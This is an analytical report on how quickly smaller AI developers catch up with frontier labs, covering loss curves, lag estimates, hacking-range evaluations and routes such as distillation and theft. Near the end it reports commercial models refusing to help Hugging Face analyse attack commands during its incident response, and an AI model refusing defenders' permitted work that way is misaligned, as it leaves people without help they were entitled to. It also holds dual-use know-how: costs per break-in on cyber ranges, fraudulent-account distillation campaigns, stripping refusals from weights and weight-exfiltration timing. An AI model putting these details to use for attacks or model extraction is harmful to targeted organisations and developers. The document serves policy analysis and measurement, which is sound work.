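Evidence on what widens or narrows the leaders' lead was scarce until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. As *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains, the loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens, so a lower value means better prediction.

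OpenAI reported a next-token prediction loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the losses of 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI measured these losses on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the models' training data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. With steady growth in compute, a power law predicts that the decline would instead slow every year.

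A compounding research advantage would produce a bend like this, but so would a backlog of ordinary progress arriving all at once. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A model known as Spud followed around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw treats the backlog as the default explanation but doesn't claim that it is definitely true.

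The rest of the record fits gw's account well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began improving again with GPT-5.3. AI-assisted research would explain the steep part of the curve but not the flat part. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape might be a measurement artefact, and adds that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data.

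The blogger nostalgebraist raises a similar doubt in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* about an index that combines many capability tests. OpenAI's scores on the index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people credit Anthropic's speedup to AI agents that help with programming, but nobody explained OpenAI's that way, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic just benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. If so, neither speedup is good evidence that the leaders' models are helping them widen their lead.

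Raschka would like to see the same chart with training operations on the horizontal axis, which would show how much compute each OpenAI model used. Followers need money to match the improvement if it came from larger training runs, but if it came from better algorithms, they need the ideas, which they may get for free when an employee changes jobs.

Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, makes the same point about what loss leaves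 out.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how fast open-weight models improve without better pretraining. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the loss of each one's base model, and fitted a line that predicts capability from that loss and the release date. Among models with the same loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the open-weight frontier as a whole. A follower whose pretraining didn't improve could therefore have kept advancing at about half the rate of the open-weight frontier, with a 95% range from 35% to 75%. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result holds for closed models.

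### Ceilings and diminishing returns

Some tasks have a performance ceiling. Classifiers passed 99% accuracy on handwritten digits in the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from further progress. A ceiling can also be practical. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a voice-controlled device that recognises a fixed set of commands and gets no better when its model learns rarer words. Once the leader reaches a ceiling, followers catch up, because cheaper training still improves their performance but not the leader's.

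Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that something similar happens even without a hard ceiling. They call models trained on small budgets "meek" and start from the usual curve for loss:

L = L0 + A·C^(−a)

C is effective compute, and L0 is the error that no amount of compute can remove. They take L0 = 1.7, A = 1,070 and a = 0.155 from earlier research. If a follower has effective compute C and the leader has R times as much, the gap between their losses is

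gap = A·C^(−a) × (1 − R^(−a))

The first factor shrinks as compute grows, while the second stays constant as long as the ratio R does. The table applies the formula to a leader with ten times the follower's effective compute, and also shows the lag if efficiency grows fourfold a year.

| Follower's effective compute (operations) | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
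| 10^20 | 2.55 | 2.29 | 0.26 | 1.7 years |
| 10^22 | 2.12 | 1.99 | 0.12 | 1.7 years |
| 10^24 | 1.90 | 1.84 | 0.06 | 1.7 years |

Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the gap in loss. The time lag doesn't change, because the follower still has to increase its effective compute tenfold to reach the leader's current position, and that takes the same amount of time in every row of the table.

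Gundlach and colleagues' own example is harder on the small developer, whose budget stays at $1,000 a year while the leader's starts at the same amount and grows 3.57-fold annually. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold for both. With these numbers, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 by year ten and about 0.01 by year twenty, when the two models are nearly indistinguishable by this measure. Yet the time the small developer needs to match the leader's current model grows throughout. It is about three years when the gap in loss peaks, nine years at year ten and almost nineteen years at year twenty.

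The timing of the peak also depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057, Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about ten years.

The gap closes faster for people who only run models. If running costs fall tenfold, a user with a fixed budget can run a model ten times as large, which takes about a hundred times as much compute to train. The available data fit this part of the argument best. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, moved closer to the best score at any price. But when Gundlach and colleagues used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the results were inconclusive, and the gap looked constant or growing.

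### When a small gap still matters

Gundlach and colleagues doubt that a model's usefulness always follows its loss closely, so a shrinking gap in loss may be less reassuring to followers, and less worrying to anyone who fears the spread of dangerous capabilities, than it seems. Only a few tokens in a large body of text involve elementary arithmetic, so a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic may have almost the same overall loss as one that hasn't. The researchers are also unsure whether their model applies to AI that learns by reinforcement or from its own synthetic data, since such systems aren't limited to imitating human text.

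In 2026 the three of them joined Fogelson and Brown to work out which measures converge. Any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, converges because everyone eventually gets close to the maximum. A measure without a maximum generally converges only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

The same model can look different under each kind of measure. Take a task that, like a network intrusion, fails if any one of its n steps fails. If the model makes an error with probability ε at each step, the longest task that it completes with probability q is

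n ≈ −ln q / ε

A model that errs on 1% of steps completes tasks of about 69 steps half the time. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles that length to about 138 steps. In Fogelson and colleagues' account, the error rate falls in proportion to the part of the loss that compute can remove. With the exponent of 0.155, a tenfold compute advantage then lets the leader complete tasks about 43% longer, and that percentage stays the same even as the gap in loss shrinks toward zero.

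Fogelson and colleagues apply this distinction to dangerous capabilities. Some capabilities do most of their harm once a model passes a fixed level, such as being able to automate a phishing campaign. Extra performance matters little after that, and many developers with small budgets may eventually reach the same level. The leader still reaches it first, and diminishing returns in loss don't help followers reach it any sooner. Other quantities, such as the number of targets an attacker can handle and the speed of exploitation, have no obvious ceiling.

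Even a tiny advantage can be valuable in a contest. In algorithmic trading, a slightly faster trader can take most of the profit, and Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep dominating such fields with only marginally better models. An attack on a well-defended network is also a contest, because the defender responds. But against human opponents, having the best model can stop mattering. Chess engines may keep improving over many more orders of magnitude of compute, yet any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. Similarly, a network defender limited to expert human skill could lose to an attacker whose model is behind the leaders'.

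### When the largest spender isn't first

A smaller developer can overtake a larger one if its advantage in efficiency is greater than the ratio between their budgets. A cheap new training method might give it that advantage. In September 2026 the AI company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computing operations, for roughly $0.5 million. It then spent about $4 million on a run ten times as large, and the resulting model predicted text better than every open base model.

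This shows how quickly a small company can pass other secondary actors, but not that Magic passed the leaders. Training Grok 4 cost an estimated 120 times as much as Magic's larger run, so Magic would have needed about 120 times xAI's efficiency to reach the same effective compute. Magic compared itself with open models, and nobody outside the closed developers knows how many of Magic's improvements those developers already have. If the leaders learn or rediscover Magic's method, their budgets put them ahead again.

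Specialisation can also substitute for spending. By 2023, several companies had trained small models that did worse than GPT-4 on general tests but better in niches such as finance. The same can happen with dangerous capabilities, particularly in biology, where training the protein predictor AlphaFold took about 10^20 operations, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's total. In such cases, the relevant comparison is between developers' budgets for that particular task, and the largest AI companies may be spending very little on it.

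Finally, an outsider can get more out of an existing model than its developer did. Much depends on the harness, the software that gives a model files, tools and a way to run programs. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo compared open-weight models with Anthropic's Claude Opus at finding software bugs. The open-weight models trailed Opus on the harder targets, but a good harness closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1 matched Opus on all the targets. It has the same base model as GLM-5, and Iozzo concludes that post-training, the training that follows pretraining, matters more than architecture.

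SRLabs, a security research company, had a similar experience with a much smaller model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 that uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time and ran on a Mac laptop. With the right tools, it produced about as many security findings on a financial app and a voting app as GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did, including some that the larger models had missed. The findings may not have been equally serious, however, and SRLabs found that local models worked best in combination with frontier ones.

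Both comparisons are with Opus, which Anthropic sells to the public, and neither shows that better tools can close the gap with Claude Mythos Preview. The leaders can also build better harnesses for their own models, which would reopen the gap unless performance on the task has a ceiling. Tooling mainly changes when somebody first gets a dangerous capability out of a model. A developer may test an open-weight model with a basic harness, find nothing alarming and publish it. Months later, an outsider with better software may find, without spending anything on training, that the model had the capability all along.

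## How long the lag is

Researchers usually measure the lag by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, because outsiders can test both and the release dates are public. They take the best open-weight model on a given day and count the months since a closed model first reached the same score. In Epoch AI's data, for example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026 on an index that combines many capability tests. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind when it came out.

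After that, the lag grew by a day every day and would have kept growing until somebody released a better open-weight model. Measuring the lag only on release days therefore gives a smaller number than averaging it over the whole year.

### General ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI published the first estimate from this index, an average lag of three months since January 2023. It put the gap in scores at about 7 points, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found a slightly larger lag of four months, or 8 points, for the first five months of 2026.

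For each day in the period, they took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because test scores are noisy, they recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous to open-weight models. When they instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

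The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), reported a longer lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It tested the model in April 2026 and compared it with the best publicly released American models, using 16 benchmarks and results from 35 models.

### Hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

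The lower figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a single skill such as reverse engineering or web exploitation. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little knowledge of security, and the hardest 8 require more than ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

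The higher figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attack skills. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't stick to a long plan.

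The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both always solved certain narrow tasks, at $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 45 attempts give a 90% chance that at least one works.

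AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, in July. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The test measures how far each model gets towards turning a flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

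Converting a gap in scores into months requires knowing when a closed model last scored 32%. Dates are available for the range The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, which AISI reported in April. Kimi K3 completed it in July, in one of ten attempts. Measured by first success, the lag was three months, and that measure matters most when an attacker can keep trying without getting caught. But Kimi K3 was less reliable than the two most reliable closed models, which completed the range in six and seven of ten attempts. It also reached only step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models.

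By October the best open-weight model for hacking was GLM-5.3. It scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, therefore put the lag at six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best closed model had reached 171 by then, but caution that some scores come from only a few tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, count five months from the announcement of Mythos Preview to when similar open-weight models arrived. Their count is shorter partly because they made it in September. It is also a looser comparison, since Mythos Preview scored 165, 5 points above GLM-5.3.

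The newest measurement, from December, compares Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) treats Mythos 5 as the frontier of closed models in June 2026. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the details. The first range is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, and the model starts inside it. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. In a harder version, the model starts outside the network with no passwords and one vulnerable website to attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed this version once in ten attempts, while Mythos 5 got no further than step 21.

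Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so one of the two models could still be much better than the other. Each successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost around $42. If failed runs cost about the same, the average cost per break-in, including failed runs, was roughly $140 on the first network and $420 on the second. Neither network had defenders who responded to the attack.

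Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the third range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held since July. By the time people could download a model with the hacking ability of June's frontier, OpenAI already had one that could break into Zero Energy.

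### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general index | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | general index | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | 16 benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | long simulated attacks | almost 7 months for GLM-5.2, more for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
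| Barry, October 2026 | cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | new simulated attacks | about 4.5 months |

Much of the extra lag that open-weight models seem to have in hacking, compared with general ability, comes from the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Barry's figure is based on where GLM-5.3's score falls among the closed models' scores. When Edwards and Emberson compared scores in a similar way, the general lag they found was also six months.

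The lag also depends on the length of the task. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on short hacking tasks but more than seven on the long attack. Small differences in reliability add up over many steps, so two models can perform almost equally on short tasks and still be months apart on a long one. The December result is an exception, with one of the shorter lags even though the attacks were long.

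That result also depends on which closed model AISI chose for comparison. When Mythos 5 came out in June, Epoch AI noted that it improved only modestly on April's Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks. If Mythos Preview would have done nearly as well on the new ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was more than six months, rather than the four and a half months measured from Mythos 5.

Finally, a model's score depends on how hard testers try to get the best out of it. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures hacking ability by the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.3 Codex, this was 3.1 hours, but it rose to 10.5 hours when the tasks the model had failed were rerun with a budget of 10 million tokens. The length has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was equivalent to roughly ten months of progress. In the same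 study, the open-weight model GLM-5 was only 5.7 months behind the closed frontier, so unequal testing effort could hide a lag of that size or double it. AISI used the same token limits for every model in its July tests, but it did no special tuning for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

### What release dates hide

All these estimates count from release dates, but a developer has a capability as soon as it finishes training the model, and may notice or disclose it only later. Suppose h_L is the time a leader holds a finished model before release, and h_F is the time a follower does. Then

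lag between finished models = lag between releases + h_L − h_F

If the releases are five months apart, and the leader held its model for four months before release and the follower for one, the follower was eight months behind. Developers rarely publish these holding times. Edwards and Emberson's estimate probably understates the gap because, as they point out, leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, business or competitive reasons.

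A model can also have more than one release date. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public two weeks later. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service in October and published the weights in November. Before it published the weights, Moonshot could cut off a customer who misused the model, so the lag that matters for misuse is a little longer than AISI's four and a half months. Followers may also curb a model's hacking ability before release, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

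Defenders' warning time starts when a developer discloses a capability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April without releasing it widely, which gave outsiders about five months' warning before GLM-5.3 and about seven before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Anthropic had said nothing until Mythos 5 in June, both warning periods would have been about two months shorter. Official measurements of follower models can also come late. AISI published its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 8 December, when the weights were already public.

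### Whose lag this is

Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are secondary actors with the money to train very large models. The measurements above show how far they are behind the leaders. An individual who only wants to use their models is hardly further behind, because renting one costs a few dollars per task. But the company that runs the computers can refuse a request or keep a record of it.

Running the model privately is harder. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they need 1.5 terabytes of memory, whereas a top gaming graphics card has about 32 gigabytes. A person at home has to use a much smaller model, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 35 billion parameters, which fits on one such card when compressed. The hosted version of that model scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's general index in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 147.3 in April 2025,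 which makes the lag on consumer hardware about ten months. That figure is rough because the uncertainty range for the Qwen model's score runs from 141 to 151 and compression usually lowers performance somewhat.

Someone with $10,000 who also chose to train the model would be years behind. Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million to train, 49,000 times that budget. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year and algorithms threefold, the lag formula gives about seven years before $10,000 can buy the same performance. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, it gives four years.

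### Can independent training explain so short a lag?

The companies that publish the best open-weight models spend far more than $10,000, but they still seem to catch up faster than their budgets should allow. Turned round, the lag formula gives the yearly growth in effective compute that a follower needs to catch up in T years:

G = R^(1/T)

The growth needed to produce a given lag depends heavily on R, the ratio of the leader's budget to the follower's. If R is ten, a lag of seven months requires the follower's effective compute to grow about 50-fold a year, and a lag of four months requires 1,000-fold growth. If R is three, the required growth falls to about 7-fold and 27-fold.

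Estimates of training compute suggest that R is well above 3. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train. It estimates 3.0 × 10^24 to 4.8 × 10^24 for the leading Chinese open-weight models of that summer, from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. That puts R between 14 and 22. Using Grok 4 instead of GPT-5 would put R above 100. Epoch labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and R may have changed since 2025.

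The distribution of chips gives a cruder check. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. That is a ratio of about 7, but it covers whole countries and every use of the chips, so the ratio between individual companies could be much larger or smaller.

The followers' training runs have grown slowly. Training DeepSeek's R1 model of May 2025 used about 4.0 × 10^24 operations, and training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 of January 2026 used 5.8 × 10^24, so compute grew about 1.7-fold a year. This figure includes the benefit of cheaper chips, because it counts operations rather than dollars. Most of the growth in followers' effective compute must therefore come from better algorithms. The table shows the lag in months that the formula predicts from the 1.7-fold growth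 and three of the earlier estimates of algorithmic progress.

| Algorithmic improvement per year | R = 3 | R = 7 | R = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8 | 14 | 19 |
| 10-fold | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 60-fold | 3 | 5 | 7 |

At the common threefold rate and an R of 7 or 14, a follower that trained independently would be 14 to 19 months behind. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months. Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold rate lowers the prediction to 8 to 11 months, which is much closer but still too long.

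The 60-fold rate fits the measurements, but it is weak evidence about independent training. MIRI derived it from models that matched earlier ones with record-low compute, and some of their developers may have learned from the leaders' models. Kimi K2.5, for example, scored 148.2 on the general index less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150.0, and it took about an eleventh of the operations to train. If Moonshot did that through better algorithms alone, algorithms were improving about 170-fold a year. A rate based on one pair of models can easily mislead, but this one is nearly three times MIRI's estimate, which is already the highest.

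Independent training is somewhat more plausible once we count the time leaders hold finished models before release. If they hold them three months longer than followers do, a measured lag of 4 to 7 months is really 7 to 10 months, about what the formula predicts at the tenfold rate. Independent training could therefore explain the whole lag if algorithms improve about as fast as Epoch AI guesses, the compute gap is no larger than the estimates for GPT-5 suggest, and the leaders hold their models back for several months. More likely, at least one of these conditions is false, and the followers get part of their capability from the leaders.

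## Routes by which a capability reaches smaller actors

Besides training its own model from scratch, a follower can get a capability in four ways. It can use the leader's model through the leader's service, download a comparable model that somebody has published, train on a stronger model's outputs, or steal what it needs.

| Route | What the actor needs | What it gets | How soon | Who can stop it |
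|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training its own model | Money, chips, data and skilled staff | A model it fully controls | Months to years after the leader | Chip suppliers and their governments, in part |
| Using a hosted model | An account and a few dollars | The capability, minus whatever the provider blocks | The day the service opens | The provider |
| Downloading published weights | Suitable hardware, owned or rented | A model it can change as it likes | The day of publication | The developer, but only before publication |
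| Distillation | Access to a stronger model and a fairly good model of its own | Some of the stronger model's ability | Weeks or months after it gets access | The stronger model's provider, in part |
| Theft | An insider or skilled hackers | The whole model, or methods that make training cheaper | Possibly before release | The developer's security staff |

### Training a model or renting one

Independent training is the most expensive route, and governments can obstruct it by restricting chips. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, DeepSeek tried to train its V4 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia chips, which significantly delayed the release. DeepSeek could still get Nvidia chips because Chinese companies have access to older ones and some restricted chips get past the export controls.

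A company with enough money can follow the leaders without copying their models. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it trained MAI-Thinking-1, a model with a trillion parameters, from scratch and without distilling any other company's model. The model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. But Microsoft is far richer than Moonshot or DeepSeek, so its success doesn't show that they could have done the same.

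Most people get a capability by using a hosted model, so the provider can refuse dangerous requests. Pilz and colleagues note that some providers also let customers partly retrain a model through the service, which gives the customer more freedom but leaves the provider in control.

Model refusals can hinder defenders as well as attackers. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated a break-in to its own systems. It first tried commercial models, but they refused to analyse the attack commands (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). It finished the analysis with its own copy of GLM-5.2.

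A customer that a provider won't serve can buy access through an intermediary. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes proxy services that resell access to Chinese AI companies through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic bans an account in these networks, another replaces it.

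### Downloading published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it. The delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights is now usually short. OpenAI took 264 days to release the largest version of GPT-2, according to Commey, while Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's own gpt-oss could be downloaded the day they were announced. Moonshot opened its hosted service for Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later.

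Published weights also give other developers a starting point for further training. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. According to a Moonshot post quoted by Willison, Cursor added more pretraining and a large amount of reinforcement learning, using computers run by a third company, Fireworks AI. Cursor therefore did not need to train a model from scratch or have its own data centre.

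Further training can add a good deal of capability to a model. Moonshot's website describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, which appeared about three months after K3, as a version of K3 with much more post-training. In principle, anyone with K3's weights and enough compute could have attempted something similar in that time. A skilled user with a model's weights can also train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

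### Distillation

Distillation lets a follower skip some of the work of developing a capability, but the follower needs a reasonably good model to begin with. It sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. It can also have the stronger model grade its own model's attempts or write practice problems for it. Anthropic saw signs of all three uses. It says DeepSeek also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced training data for a reasoning model.

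Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in February 2026. It said that MiniMax had more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. Assuming an average of 5,000 tokens per exchange and a price of $25 per million tokens, these exchanges would have cost about $2 million in total. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be small compared with the $141 million that MiniMax alone spent on computing for research and development in a year.

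Copying can also start almost immediately after a model's release. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But distillation requires access to the model, so followers can't use this route while the leader keeps the model to itself.

Anthropic's accusation was one of several in 2026:

- Earlier in February, Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. The same month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying in a memo to the US Congress.
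- In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports.
- On 8 September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says their advisory lists which American models each company went after. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports the agencies' view that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy.
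- On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its reasoning models, in a campaign that used a new way around encryption.
- By late October Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the agencies' allegations the next day (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because it consists of the accusers' own records. Anthropic says it traced Moonshot's accounts by matching data to the public profiles of senior staff, which would be strong evidence if others could see it. OpenAI offered no hard evidence that Moonshot was behind the campaign it described, according to Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation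 attack* (2026). When US officials made similar claims about Kimi K3 in July, researchers objected that there was no evidence and pointed to the model's technical innovations, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026).

The American companies also have a stake in the matter because they compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls. Reuters, which has no such stake, published a review in November that found Chinese developers using the outputs of American models to train smaller systems. Radar Digital's *China expands use of US AI models for training* (2026) reports that the investigation drew on more than 300 documents. That makes it hard to doubt that the practice exists, but News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026) adds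 that its prevalence and its effect on the technology race remain uncertain.

### How much of the lag distillation explains

There is no good estimate of how much distillation shortens the lag. Anthropic says that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models, but gives no figure. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz says he thinks distillation from Claude is clearly part of the explanation for K3, but nowhere near all of it.

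A crude way to estimate how much distillation shortens the lag is to subtract the measured lag from the lag that independent training would produce. For a follower with a seventh to a fourteenth of the leader's compute, the difference is 1 to 7 months if algorithms improve tenfold a year, and 7 to 15 months if they improve threefold. Published research, employees who change jobs and errors in the compute estimates could also account for part of that difference, so the calculation is very weak evidence of distillation's effect.

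The volume of copying also doesn't establish how much it contributed to the followers' progress. MiniMax had almost 90 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did, yet DeepSeek's models have been among the leading open-weight ones this year and MiniMax's have been less prominent. This suggests that copying doesn't explain most of the followers' progress, but Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, and a small number of well-chosen examples may teach a model more than millions of ordinary ones.

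Some people look for signs of distillation in the finished model. The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness in hacking and mathematics, compared with its high scores on popular benchmarks, could be one, but less training in those subjects would produce the same pattern. Mowshowitz observes that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's general index was in line with the earlier trend for Chinese models. That counts against a sudden boost from copying the newest Claude models, but steady copying could have contributed to the trend.

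To properly estimate how much a stronger model's outputs help, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with those outputs and once without, and compare the results. The companies best placed to do this have no reason to publish what they find.

### Theft

A thief can take a model's weights or the methods behind it. Stolen weights provide the whole capability at once, perhaps before the developer has released the model or noticed what it can do. Stolen methods only reduce the compute needed to train a model with that capability. If a follower's effective compute grows fourfold a year, a method that halves the compute needed lets it reach the capability six months sooner.

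Model weights are large, so stealing them takes time, which gives the developer a chance to notice. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed. Copying that much over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes about 31 hours. If the developer limits suspicious outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, copying takes more than four months. The theft of a training method is harder to notice, because the method may fit on a few pages or in an employee's memory.

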